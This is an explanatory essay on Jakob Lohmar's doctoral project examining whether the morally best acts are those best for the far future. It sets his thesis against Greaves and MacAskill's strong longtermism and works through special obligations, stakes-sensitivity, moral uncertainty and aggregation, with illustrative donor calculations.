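# Jakob Lohmar on the case for and against longtermism

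## What Lohmar has written and which longtermist claim he examines

Longtermism is a family of views in moral philosophy on which effects on the far future are especially important morally now. Its defenders point to the huge number of people who could live in the coming centuries and millennia, and to how present choices affect whether those people will exist and how good their lives will be. Jakob Lohmar, a moral philosopher at the University of Oxford, examines one version of the view in his doctoral dissertation. He asks whether the morally best things we can do now are those with the best effects on the far future.

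The answer matters to anyone with money to give or a career to choose. If it is yes, they act best by working to prevent a catastrophe that would cut off humanity's future, and fighting extreme poverty comes second. Lohmar builds a case for that answer and then raises a doubt. Even if we do the most good by aiming at the far future, it might still be morally better to help people who are alive today. Someone persuaded by this doubt could accept all the longtermists' calculations and still think it right to keep giving to the poor.

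### The record

The main text is *Longtermism about the Moral Goodness of Acts*, a one-paragraph description of Lohmar's dissertation. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation that gave him a scholarship, put it online on 6 July 2022. Lohmar sketches the argument for his thesis and then considers non-consequentialist reasons, which are moral reasons that do not come from the value of an act's outcome. His examples are promises and special obligations, which are duties owed to particular people because of one's relation to them. He hedges his objections with "perhaps" and "might" and ends with a question. Because the text is a plan for a dissertation, it is good evidence of which considerations he takes seriously but poor evidence of what he eventually concluded.

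In his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion board of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, Lohmar describes himself as an Oxford DPhil (doctoral) student writing on longtermism "with a focus on non-consequentialist considerations and moral uncertainty". Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral reasons or theories are correct. He had taught seminars on it in Germany, where he studied philosophy and some economics and helped to run a local effective altruism group in Bonn. He writes that after the doctorate he plans to keep contributing to global priorities research, the academic study of which problems most deserve resources.

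Lohmar's two longer texts are about whether many small benefits to animals can outweigh a human life, and neither discusses longtermism. The first, *The Moral Importance of Low Welfare Species* (2024), is an essay that won the graduate category of that year's National Oxford Uehiro Prize in Practical Ethics. He developed it into an article, *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* (2025), in the *Journal of Practical Ethics* (volume 13, number 1). In the essay he declined to settle on a general principle for such cases, and in the article he tentatively proposes one. The link to longtermism is indirect. "Aggregation", the adding up of benefits to different individuals, is one of the keywords of the dissertation project, and the usual case for longtermism adds up benefits to an enormous number of future people.

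In the 2025 article, Lohmar still gives Oxford as his affiliation. He thanks the Böll Foundation for its scholarship and EA Funds, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, for a grant. Web searches turn up no finished thesis by him, no article on longtermism, and no paper in the working paper series of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research institute that ran from 2018 to 2025 and also took papers from outside scholars. The project description and the forum profile are therefore the only evidence found for his position on longtermism, and this evidence is thin.

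Hayden Wilkinson thanks Lohmar for comments on drafts of *How to neglect the long term*, a paper on the institute's website. Wilkinson argues that critics who would reject longtermism even if we had promising means of benefiting vast numbers of future people must accept severe theoretical drawbacks. An objection from special obligations is of this kind, since it grants that we have such means.

### Weak and strong, value and duty

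Weak longtermists think the far future is one of the key moral priorities of our time, while strong longtermists think it is the most important one. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) defend a version of the weaker claim about institutions, that improving the value of the long-term future is a key moral priority when we build or shape them. A finance minister who accepts the weak view can treat pandemic prevention and present-day hospitals as competing priorities of comparable standing, but one who accepts the strong view has to put the far future first in the decisions that matter most.

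The best-known statement of the strong view is *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They divide the view into a claim about value and a claim about duty. In the 2021 version of the paper, each claim has two parts and applies only to the most important decisions agents face today.

The claim about value is axiological strong longtermism (axiology is the theory of what is good and how good it is). This is the view that, in those important decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. The far future here is everything after some distant date, such as a hundred years from the decision. Since nobody knows what will come of an option, how good it is is usually measured by its expected value, which is the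 sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

The claim about duty, deontic strong longtermism, is that in the same decisions one ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future and that has much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future.

Both claims are restricted to the most important decisions, so Greaves and MacAskill are not committed to the view that the far future should settle everyday choices, such as whether to keep a lunch appointment. Their leading example is a philanthropist whose money could go to any cause. They also make the step from value to duty explicit and defend it with a separate argument, the stakes-sensitivity argument, which depends on how much value is at stake.

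### Where Lohmar's thesis belongs

Lohmar's thesis, which he says he is stating "roughly", is that the morally best actions now open to us are those with the best effects on the far future. This wording ranks acts by their moral goodness and matches neither of Greaves and MacAskill's claims. He does not compare his thesis with theirs in the project description, so its relation to them is inferred from his wording.

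We can at least safely infer that Lohmar is not just restating the claim about value. He allows that the fight against extreme poverty might be the morally best cause to take up "even if we can bring about the most good" by aiming at the far future, which would be a contradiction if "morally best" simply meant "producing the best outcome".

The evidence for the other half, that his thesis is weaker than a claim about duty, is that he never writes that we are required to do the morally best act. In ordinary moral thinking, the best act isn't always required. Giving a kidney to a stranger is better than keeping it, but few people believe that everybody must give one. Some philosophers, however, hold that we are always required to do the best act. If Lohmar agrees with them, his thesis comes to much the same as deontic strong longtermism, and nothing in the project description rules out that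 he does.

A donor's choice shows how the claims differ. Suppose the donor has 10,000 dollars and is choosing between a charity that protects people in extreme poverty from malaria and a group that works to reduce existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that would end humanity or ruin its future for good. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that giving to the malaria charity has an expected value of 10, nearly all of it within the next few decades, while giving to the risk group has an expected value of 1,000, nearly all of it in the far future. The best option overall is then also the best for the far future, as axiological strong longtermism would lead one to expect. So far this is only a comparison of outcomes, which a bystander with no money to give could also accept.

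If the donor also grew up in the region where the malaria charity works and owes a good deal to the people there, the moral reasons change even though the two expected values stay the same. If the debt is weighty enough, giving to the malaria charity is the morally better act. In that case Lohmar's thesis is wrong about this choice, although axiological strong longtermism is still right about it. Lohmar suggests that we may have obligations to present people and the next generation in general, which would put almost every donor in a similar position.

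Suppose the donor again has no debt and every moral reason favours the risk group, so Lohmar's thesis holds, but the donor still sends the money to the malaria charity. If deontic strong longtermism is true and covers the choice, the donor has done something wrong. Lohmar's thesis alone does not support that verdict, because it implies only that the donor did something good when a better option was available.

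Anyone who accepts deontic strong longtermism, the claim about duty, is committed to something close to Lohmar's thesis, at least in the important decisions, but one can accept Lohmar's thesis without accepting the claim about duty. If one ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future, and a wrong act is never the morally best one available, then the morally best act must be among those options. The natural ranking of the three claims by strength, with duty first, Lohmar's thesis second and value last, is therefore about right at the top.

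The claims at the bottom of the order are harder to rank, because Lohmar's thesis could be true of a choice where the claim about value is false. Suppose the gift to the risk group were instead worth 8 and the gift to the malaria charity 10, but the donor had made a fortune by building nuclear weapons. A duty to help undo the danger might then make the gift to the risk group morally better, although it would do slightly less good. Strictly, then, neither claim implies the other. But the argument Lohmar sketches for his thesis relies on expected value. Anyone who argues this way must show that the far future holds most of the value, and also that the non-consequentialist reasons either are too weak to change the ranking of acts or favour the far future too.

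His statement is also looser than Greaves and MacAskill's. They refer to options that are *near*-best, while he refers to the best. Read literally, his thesis would be false if the morally best act were slightly worse for the far future than another act but much better for people now. Presumably "roughly" is there to allow for such cases. He writes of acts with the best effects, but his supporting argument concerns the good we can do in expectation, so the sensible reading is that he means expected effects. He also doesn't say whether "we" means individuals or whole societies. This could matter a good deal, because Barrett and Schmidt argue that the standard case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individual action. If they are right, the thesis is harder to defend for a lone donor than for a government.

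Lohmar ends the project description by asking what is morally best "in light of our moral uncertainty", and this question contains a further version of the thesis. The donor may not know whether the debt to the people back home is a real moral reason, or how strong it is. If there is no such reason, the gift to the risk group is the best act, but it may not be the best act for someone who thinks there may well be one. Lohmar says he will take this uncertainty into account, which a real donor would need him to do.

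### Comparing causes

The donor's problem is what effective altruists call cause prioritisation, which means deciding which broad problem to work on rather than choosing the best project within one. Lohmar has argued in forum comments that this distinction depends on how finely one divides up the causes. His example is a list of AI causes that MacAskill proposed, including AI safety, the welfare of digital minds and the risk of AI-assisted coups. Research comparing these compares different causes if one uses MacAskill's list, but options within a single cause if one groups them all under "AI". Even the choice between present and far-future people, which looks like a clear comparison of causes, falls within a single cause if both are grouped under "human welfare".

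He raised the point against an analysis which found that only 8 per cent of prioritisation work compared causes. Dividing causes more finely would tend to raise that share, but he thought the finding was probably robust. He suggested repeating the analysis with about 15 causes to see whether anything significant changed.

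## The case for putting the far future first, and the reasons against it

Lohmar supports his thesis with the usual longtermist argument that we can do much more good in expectation by aiming at the far future than at the present, because so many people could live then and we can affect both their well-being and whether they exist. His example, in the outline that the Heinrich Böll Foundation published, is existential risk. Reducing the danger from nuclear war or extreme climate change could have a higher expected value than anything we might do for the present or near future, because an existential catastrophe would deny every later generation the chance of a good life.

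Lohmar gives no figures, but Greaves and MacAskill supply enough of them to show how the argument works.

### How the numbers work

In the scenario with the fewest future people, of the six that Greaves and MacAskill tabulate, humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species, roughly 10,000 centuries. At 10 billion lives per century, that would be 100 trillion people still to come. Wilkinson thinks our descendants may well outnumber us by more than 100,000 to 1, which would mean over 800 trillion people.

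Suppose a project would reduce the risk of human extinction by one in a billion. This figure is invented, and nobody could measure such a small change. Multiplying that reduction by 100 trillion lives gives 100,000 expected lives saved. Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for near-term good is handing out insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000. Saving 100,000 lives with bednets would cost $400 million, so the project does more good in expectation if it costs less than that. The donor with $10,000 could save two or three lives with bednets. The gift to the risk group would do as much good in expectation if it reduced the risk of extinction by only one in 40 trillion.

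The argument uses the expected number of future people, and Greaves and MacAskill point out that optimistic possibilities affect this number far more than pessimistic ones do. A 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people halves it. But suppose someone expects 10 billion people per century for a million years, or 100 trillion in total, and then gives a 1 per cent chance to a trillion people per century for 100 million years. That small chance multiplies the expected number by about 100. With space settlement, the totals become so large that the estimate depends almost entirely on the most extravagant scenario one takes seriously. The argument therefore withstands ordinary pessimism, but the larger estimates depend on scenarios nobody can check. The figure of 100 trillion, at least, does not depend on space settlement or digital minds.

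The argument does require humanity to last. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists often treat risk over humanity's whole future as the risk in a single period, ignore the risks that would remain after a successful intervention, and neglect changes in population size. If we add the remaining risks to the example by assuming a 1 per cent risk of extinction in every century, humanity can expect to last about 100 centuries rather than 10,000, and the expected number of future people falls to a trillion. The same project then saves 1,000 expected lives, and it does more good per dollar than bednets only if it costs less than 4 million dollars. So someone who thinks the world will stay dangerous has less reason to pay for a small reduction in this century's risk. Thorstad concludes that correcting the three mistakes pushes the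 value of reducing existential risk well below the leading estimates, perhaps far enough to threaten the longtermist case. Lohmar writes only that reducing these risks "could" have the higher expected value, which is compatible with Thorstad's result, but his thesis requires that it actually does.

### Adding lives and improving lives

Bednets mostly save children who already exist, but nearly all the people in the 100,000 expected lives would otherwise never be born. Anyone who counts those lives as a benefit therefore assumes that it is good to add good lives to the world. Many philosophers reject this assumption. Some of them think that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, and that never being born is bad for nobody. On their view, the project's only benefit is to people who would otherwise die. About 8 billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-billion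 reduction in risk saves about 8 expected lives.

Lohmar has some sympathy for the assumption. In a forum comment, he granted that it is common sense to think we have more reason to make people happy than to make happy people, but he called intuitions about this "rather fragile". He imagined a choice between doubling one person's happiness and using the same resources to create a second person just as happy as the first. If we create her and she is grateful for her life, he wrote, it intuitively seems that we made the right decision.

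Greaves and MacAskill also argue, without relying on adding lives, that we can improve the expected well-being of future people if a large population will exist anyway (Southan 2022, *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*). Suppose, again with invented figures, that a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of making 100 trillion lives 1 per cent better. Its expected benefit equals 1,000 whole lives. Lohmar's case includes this possibility too, since he refers to future people's well-being as well as their existence.

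Even this version faces an objection, known as the non-identity problem. Any act that changes the course of history also changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born. The better future will mostly contain different people from the worse one, so there may be nobody for whom it is better. To count the improvement as a benefit, one has to accept that it is better for well-off people to exist than for other, worse-off people to exist in their place. This is easier to believe than that adding lives is good, but some philosophers deny it too.

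### Special obligations

Lohmar's challenge is strongest if we grant that the future is vast, that its people matter as much as we do, and that work on existential risk does the most good. A parent can pay for their own child's operation or give the same money to a charity that would save five other children. Many people believe the parent acts better by paying for the operation, because they think being someone's parent gives one a reason to help that has nothing to do with which outcome is best. They need not think the child's life is worth more than five others.

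Lohmar bases the special obligations he has in mind on our personal relations with present people and the next generation. We live alongside present people, depend on their work and share institutions with them, and we are raising the next generation, but we have no dealings with anyone in the year 10,000.

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, observes that philosophers have discussed longtermism mainly within consequentialism and have said less about what it means for deontologists, who think that duties and rights can matter apart from outcomes. Several philosophers have nevertheless worked on parts of Lohmar's problem. None of the works discussed here responds to his project, and the connections to it are inferences.

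In the donor's original choice, the malaria charity had an expected value of 10 and the risk group 1,000. If special obligations simply multiply the weight of a benefit, they have to multiply it by more than 100 to justify choosing the malaria charity. The parent's choice supports a factor of five, and perhaps many people would accept ten or twenty, but it is hard to believe that we owe our contemporaries in general a hundred times as much as we owe anyone else. And a large enough estimate of the future's size will outweigh any fixed factor.

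A weight that keeps shrinking with time would do better. In *Partiality and pure time preference* (2022), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen examines "discounting for kinship", the view that we may give less weight to later generations because we may be partial to those closer to us. He answers Derek Parfit's objections, then sets out several apparent limitations of the view, which he thinks largely disappear for decisions that concern the global community.

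Even at a discount rate of only 1 per cent a year, a person living 1,000 years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth as much as a person today. The 100 trillion future people together then count for about as much as 10 billion present ones, and the project that reduces extinction risk by one in a billion is worth 10 expected lives instead of 100,000. But it is hard to explain why kinship should justify a weight that keeps falling for ever, since we owe something even to complete strangers. If everyone in the far future counted for one thousandth as much as a present person, the project would still be worth 100 expected lives.

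In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), Stefan Riedener argues that caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. His reason concerns the effect on the person who cares, whereas Mogensen's concerns the relation between generations. It is less clear that Riedener's reason helps Lohmar. If helping the far future would make my life less meaningful, that may excuse me from doing it, but I could still think that someone who did it anyway had acted better than I did. Lohmar needs reasons that make near-term work morally better, as special obligations do.

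The appeal to personal relations has its own weakness in Lohmar's example, because most people in extreme poverty are strangers to most donors. A donor in Oxford has a personal relation to a sister or a neighbour, but it isn't obvious what personal relation the donor has to a child in rural Malawi. Harry Lloyd has a bolder proposal that would cover the child. He defends a view he calls Robust Temporalism, on which closeness in time by itself always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save people. He compares this to the special obligations that many philosophers already accept, and he admits that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss the view out of hand. The view doesn't require a personal relation between the donor and the child, but its defenders have to explain why distance in time should matter morally when distance in space presumably does not.

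We may have special obligations to future people too. Unruh argues in *On our special relationship with future generations* that they are unlike strangers in a faraway galaxy because we bring them into existence, and that this gives us special responsibilities. Her argument is most convincing for the next generation, which Lohmar already groups with the present. We bring people 10,000 years from now into existence only through hundreds of generations of other parents, and it is hard to see how we could owe something to a particular one of them when almost anything we do changes which people will exist.

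Finally, a society might fully meet its obligations to present people. Lohmar pointed out in another forum comment that even Greaves and MacAskill's strong longtermism is a claim about how to use the next portion of resources. It does not imply that a society should spend all or even half of its resources on the long term, and he used 10 per cent as an example. If a society can meet its special obligations with the other 90 per cent, those obligations give it no reason to withhold the 10 per cent. The challenge is stronger if the obligations are still unmet, as they plausibly are while hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty.

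### When the stakes are high

Greaves and MacAskill's stakes-sensitivity argument, which they use to move from claims about value to claims about duty, is a serious threat to all of these reasons. Its principle is that one ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious constraints apply and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. A constraint is a moral limit on how we may bring about good outcomes, such as the prohibition on killing one person to save others. Giving to the risk group violates no constraint, and it costs the donor exactly as much as giving to the malaria charity. So if axiological strong longtermism is true, the donor ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future.

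The same reasoning applies to special obligations, although the principle does not explicitly mention them. Saving a drowning stranger outweighs a promise to meet a friend for lunch, and saving enough lives outweighs a more serious promise. If the good at stake can grow without limit while the obligation stays the same, the good will eventually outweigh it, and the good at stake in a vast future seems more than large enough.

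Mogensen (2019), in *Staking our future*, argues that this picture of weights on a scale, though natural, is wrong. In his main example, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a man called Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match with an hour left to play. Many people think we ought to free Jones however many viewers would be annoyed. But each viewer's enjoyment is worth something, so with enough viewers the total value of letting the match continue can be as large as we like. The stakes are then very high, and choosing the better outcome would violate no constraint and require no personal sacrifice, yet we ought not to choose it. Mogensen adds that his argument would still work if freeing Jones were merely permitted.

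A defender of the principle might say that freeing Jones is the better outcome. Mogensen answers with a series of choices. Sparing a large group pain slightly milder than Jones's is better than sparing Jones. Sparing a much larger group pain that is slightly milder again is better still, and so on down to the annoyed viewers. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then letting the match continue is the better outcome.

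The same series doesn't show that we ought to leave Jones where he is, because "ought to do this rather than that" is arguably not transitive. Mogensen borrows an example about a runaway train from Frances Kamm and Johann Frick. We ought to divert the train so that it kills one person rather than let it kill five. We ought to let it kill the five rather than push that one person in front of it, which would stop the train but leave the person with a life barely worth living. But it isn't true that we ought to divert the train rather than push the person, since the five survive either way and the one is better off injured than dead. So one outcome can be much better than another without our having a correspondingly strong reason to bring it about. Whether far-future benefits are relevantly like the viewers' enjoyment depends on where aggregation stops.

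Mogensen's other argument starts from the non-identity problem. If the people in a neglected future would not have existed otherwise, and their lives are still worth living, it is hard to name anyone we have wronged by neglecting it. He finds it at least initially plausible that, for this reason, axiological longtermism is true and deontic longtermism is false, even if the long-run value at stake is astronomical. This would also support Lohmar's challenge, since present people can have claims on us that far-future people cannot.

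Greaves and MacAskill's principle seems to presuppose a general duty to do the most good, though we may be excused when this would require a large personal sacrifice. In *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, her chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, Unruh suggests that deontologists can deny that this duty exists. She defends the view that we have to help others often enough, but have some freedom to choose whom we help and how, even when the best option would require little sacrifice. On this view, a donor who gives generously to the malaria charity has done nothing wrong.

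Defenders of stakes-sensitivity have replied that we should ask which option moral reasons best support, not which option is a duty. Suppose your finger is resting on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning swimmer, and pressing it requires no sacrifice. Pressing it is clearly better, whether or not we call it a duty, and a good person deciding what to do wants to know which option is best rather than the least they must do. On this reading, the "ought" in deontic strong longtermism is about what is most worth choosing. Unruh anticipated this kind of reply and objected that if helping present people and helping future people both go beyond duty, it is unclear what difference the higher stakes make. The answer is that they affect which act is better.

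Lohmar examines this kind of claim. His thesis ranks acts by their moral goodness, so he could accept everything Unruh writes about the limits of duty and still be a longtermist in his sense of the term. Permissions to favour one's own interests don't affect this ranking, because they only excuse us from doing what is best. But Lohmar's challenge remains, because special obligations are among the moral reasons that determine which act is best.

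Commenting on a post that made this reply, Lohmar emphatically agreed that philosophers interpret "deontic" too narrowly and neglect more interesting questions than what we are obliged to do. But he still thought Mogensen had a good objection. He wrote that an act's superb consequences might give us only a relatively weak reason to perform it, which other moral considerations could outweigh. This is a better basis for his challenge than the idea that special obligations are enormously strong. If our reasons to do good do not grow in proportion to the good, an ordinary obligation might be enough to outweigh them.

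The post's author replied that we would then have to think we ought to do one thing while hoping we would fail and do the other. Lohmar had already suggested that how preferable an outcome is might not reflect every morally relevant feature of the act that leads to it. But he conceded that this belief and hope looked like "a strange combination indeed" and wrote that he would need to think more about it.

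### Deciding without knowing which view is right

Lohmar's question about moral uncertainty is for people who are unsure whether special obligations outweigh the good we could do for the far future. Suppose, with invented figures, that a donor is 10 per cent confident in a view on which the far-future gift is vastly better, and 90 per cent confident in one on which obligations to present people make the near-term gift better.

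| | Far-future gift | Near-term gift |
|---|---|---|
| View held at 10 per cent | 1,000 | 1 |
| View held at 90 per cent | 1 | 100 |
| Average weighted by confidence | 100.9 | 90.1 |

If the donor goes by the weighted average, the far-future gift wins, although the donor is fairly sure the near-term gift is better. If the donor follows the more likely view, the near-term gift wins. The weighted result is also sensitive to the numbers used. Replacing 1,000 with 500, a mild correction compared with Thorstad's, lowers the far-future gift's score to only 50.9, and it loses. It also loses if the donor's confidence in the first view drops from 10 to 9 per cent.

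With a larger future, the result is less sensitive to small changes in the donor's confidence. If the first view gave the far-future gift a score of 100,000, the donor would have to be more than 99.9 per cent confident in the other view for the near-term gift to come out ahead. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord showed a related effect. As the number of lives at stake grows, weighting theories by our confidence in them leads us towards the option favoured by theories that add up well-being across lives, even if we think those theories unlikely. A critic could say that an improbable theory should not determine our decisions just because it involves large numbers.

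It is also doubtful that the two rows of scores share a scale. A theory that adds up well-being comes with quantities, but the idea of a debt to one's contemporaries gives no reason to value that debt at 100 of the same units. If the scores in the second row were doubled, the near-term gift would win easily. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, proposes that how we compare and combine moral theories should depend on what those theories contain, so there may be no single formula for every pair. A donor who distrusts all such formulas could split the money in proportion to confidence, giving 1,000 dollars to the risk group and 9,000 to the malaria charity.

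Lohmar has not published an answer to his question. But the uncertainty he describes is partly about "what relative strengths" our moral reasons have. A donor who just followed the more likely view would ignore those strengths, so Lohmar's wording fits better with some form of weighing the views against each other. Weighing them raises the problem of finding a common scale.

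## Whether many small benefits can outweigh a large one

The project that reduces the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 100,000 lives in expectation, but it gives each of the 100 trillion future people only one extra chance in a billion of having a life. The total is large only because so many tiny gains are added together. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, calls adding gains in this way a crucial moral assumption of the longtermist argument. Philosophers have debated it since the 1970s, when John Taurek asked whether the numbers should count. Lohmar does not discuss it in his project description.

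Cases like that of Jones and the World Cup viewers are the usual reason for doubting the assumption. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, uses a similar case, in which a bystander seems required to stop a driverless train to save an unconscious man on the track, however many passengers this makes late. But saving ten people from quadriplegia also seems more important than saving one from death, so we can't refuse to add up benefits altogether. Partial aggregation fits both judgments. On this view, smaller benefits can together outweigh a larger one, but only if each is big enough to be relevant to it. Saving someone from quadriplegia is relevant to saving a life in this way, unlike sparing a passenger a delay.

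### How strong are the claims of far-future people?

Curran accepts that long-term projects usually do far more good in expectation, and she sets aside the non-identity problem, so that far-future people can have claims on us just as present people do. But she argues that these claims are so weak that partial aggregation rules them out.

In her main case, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients, who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly survive with it, or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk. It would save 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment.

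Suppose we judge people's claims ex ante, by how much each option improves their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Each patient goes from certain death to near-certain survival, while each citizen's risk of death falls by one in two million. Someone who rejects all aggregation compares these claims one pair at a time and treats the patients. A partial aggregationist must decide whether the citizens' claims are relevant to the patients'. Curran adapts an idea from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, that my claim is relevant to yours only if I would be permitted to let you suffer your harm rather than accept mine. In her example, Harry sees a child choking across a road and must go to help, even at a very small risk of being hit by a car. Claims against tiny risks of death are therefore irrelevant to claims against a large risk of death, and Arthur must treat the patients.

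A weakness of the test is that it applies to only one Harry at a time. If 100 million people each accepted a separate one-in-two-million risk of death to save the same ten patients, about 50 of them would die. It is hard to believe that this is morally required, even if no single person could reasonably refuse.

Judging claims ex post, by how people fare in the possible outcomes, could avoid the problem if the citizens' risks were independent of one another. Arthur could then expect about 50 people to die for lack of the research, and he could justify himself to the patients by pointing to those deaths, whoever the victims turn out to be. But an AI catastrophe would kill everyone in the country or nobody, so there is no outcome in which 50 people die. Curran concludes that the ex post theorist must consider 100 million possible deaths and discount each claim to the five-in-ten-million difference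 the research makes. Arthur is almost sure that nobody will die because he treated the patients, so he has no comparable justification for letting the patients die.

The donor's choice is similar. The extinction project gives each future person a claim 500 times weaker than that of a citizen in Arthur's case. The malaria charity does not give anyone near-certain rescue either, but the people it helps have much stronger claims. If we assume a bednet costs $5, then at $4,000 per life saved, each net has about one chance in 800 of saving someone. That is over a million times better than one in a billion. Malaria deaths are also independent enough that the donor can expect to save two or three children. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* argues that contractualism, the view that morality is about what we can justify to those affected by our actions, supports giving to the Against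 Malaria Foundation (AMF), which funds bednets.

A longtermist could reply that Curran discounts too early. One death is relevant to another, so we could first decide which claims are relevant, then add up the 100 million claims, and only then multiply by the probability. Curran answers with the example of a new flight path over an island where one person lives. The route saves many travellers time but exposes the islander to a tiny risk of death from a falling plane. If we decide relevance before discounting, convenience can never count against death, and we could never open the route. Curran allows exceptions to her argument. Money left in trust might benefit future people with high probability, and we might give extra weight to future people who would otherwise be very badly off.

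She concludes that in such cases we are not even permitted to choose the long-term project. She is uneasy about this, because by the same reasoning much present-day spending on natural disasters would be wrong, and she thinks a plausible moral theory should at least permit us to guard against catastrophes. She suspects that no theory can consistently permit this and also imply that we should save the man on the track.

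Others think the problem is how we judge claims under risk. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, keeps partial aggregation but argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than certain harm of the same kind to a few. Francis objects that the ex ante view gives implausible priority to identified victims over statistical ones, and that the ex post view fails to respect the separateness of persons, the idea that nobody experiences the sum of different people's harms. If this is right, partial aggregation need not exclude work on existential risk. Karri Heikkinen thinks strong longtermism conflicts so deeply with such views that longtermists do better to argue against them than to adapt to them.

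### The price of rejecting longtermism

A critic might go further than Curran and deny that the far-future option is better. Wilkinson works out what else a critic must accept if they would deny this whatever the facts were. These results concern value, not duty, so they do not directly answer Curran.

The simplest of them needs only three people in each outcome. In the table, 1 is a great life, 0 is a merely okay life, and a dash means the person never exists.

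| Outcome | Present person | Future A | Future B | Future C | Future D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great present, okay future | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Okay present, great future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Rearranged | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

The rearranged outcome has two great lives and one okay life, as does the outcome with the great future. If it doesn't matter who has which life, these two outcomes are equally good. But the rearranged outcome is better than the one with the great present, because the same three people exist in both, A is better off and nobody is worse off. If "at least as good as" is transitive, the great future is better than the great present. A critic can reject this argument by insisting that it matters who has which life, but Wilkinson then reaches the same conclusion by assuming only that we can always rank two outcomes with equally many people.

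To bring in risk, Wilkinson starts with a great future that is guaranteed and makes it slightly less likely but vastly better, then repeats the step until its probability is only one in 1,000. If every step is an improvement, this small chance of an enormously better future is better than a sure benefit to everyone alive. A critic who accepts transitivity can reject this conclusion only by holding that, at some point, no gain, however large, makes up for a slight drop in probability.

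This argument doesn't weigh many small benefits against one large one, so a critic can't dismiss it by pointing to the man on the track. But it relies on future lives being extraordinarily good. For everyone to gain in expectation by swapping a guaranteed great life for a one-in-1,000 chance of a fantastic one, the fantastic life must be over 1,000 times as far above an okay life as the great one is. Longtermists mostly argue that the stakes are high because there could be so many future people, which again raises the question of whether benefits can be added up across people.

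Wilkinson also argues that we must rank outcomes by some sum of everyone's well-being. This follows from three premises: what happened in ancient Egypt shouldn't matter when we compare two options, since neither can change it; people's identities don't matter; and an outcome containing only one person is better if that person is better off. The values being added need not be ordinary numbers, so the argument doesn't quite refute someone who thinks that no number of headaches is as bad as a death. But it does imply that helping more people is better when the benefits are the same size.

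Wilkinson suspects that these consequences are harder to accept than longtermism, and recommends that critics dispute the facts instead, as Thorstad does. Curran could still accept all of the results. "Ought to do this rather than that" may not be transitive, as Mogensen's runaway train example suggested, so a series of outcomes, each better than the last, need not create a corresponding series of duties. If the ranking of acts in Lohmar's thesis is transitive, arguments like Wilkinson's may have some force there too, but nothing Lohmar has published settles this.

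### One human life and very many small animals

Lohmar's 2025 article is about a different kind of small benefit. He defines a species' welfare range as the difference between the highest and lowest lifetime well-being its members can realistically have. He calls a species "low-welfare" if its range is at least several orders of magnitude smaller than ours. A species with less than 0.1 per cent of the human range would qualify. Invertebrates are probably low-welfare if they have any welfare at all, and many fish, birds and small mammals may be too. Lohmar asks whether we should ever benefit some number of these animals rather than save one human life. Donors face a version of this question when they choose between protecting people from deadly tropical diseases and improving the treatment of farmed salmon.

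The argument for always saving the human starts from the fact that an animal's welfare range limits how much it can gain. In a low-welfare species that range is tiny compared with ours, so even the largest benefit to one member is tiny compared with saving a human life. The argument also relies on a principle Lohmar calls Irrelevance of Tiny Benefits: no number of benefits can outweigh a benefit to another individual if each of them is tiny by comparison. It follows that saving any number of these animals cannot outweigh saving one human.

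The principle offers an attractive explanation of why we should save one life rather than cure any number of mild headaches. Some philosophers, including Alastair Norcross, who introduced that case, think that curing enough headaches would outweigh saving the life. Lohmar takes this view seriously, but he tries to show that the principle fails even if no number of headaches outweighs a life.

Lohmar's counterexample to Irrelevance of Tiny Benefits is a species whose welfare range is far larger than ours, perhaps because its members live far longer or feel far more intensely. Suppose we can give one of them a benefit a million times larger than the largest possible human benefit, or use the same resources to give that largest human benefit to each of a billion humans. Helping the humans does a thousand times as much good in total. But each human benefit is tiny compared with the creature's,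 so the principle requires us to help the creature, even if there were a trillion humans. Lohmar finds this clearly wrong. He thinks such creatures should not have absolute priority over us, though he doesn't claim that humans should usually come first.

A defender of the principle could object that Lohmar relies on us to add up the human benefits, which we are not supposed to do with headaches. The defender could ask why a total a thousand times larger is decisive in one case but not in the other. Lohmar answers that each of the billion humans gains something significant, while someone rid of a mild headache does not. This requires a standard of significance, which could be a fixed threshold that human lives pass and the lives of shrimp do not. He calls this "suspiciously convenient and anthropocentric", since members of the high-welfare species would presumably put the threshold above anything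 a human can gain. He also doesn't accept that some human goods are infinitely better than anything an animal can have. He thinks such views have implausible implications for human well-being, and he doubts we would defer to a species whose goods were infinitely better than ours.

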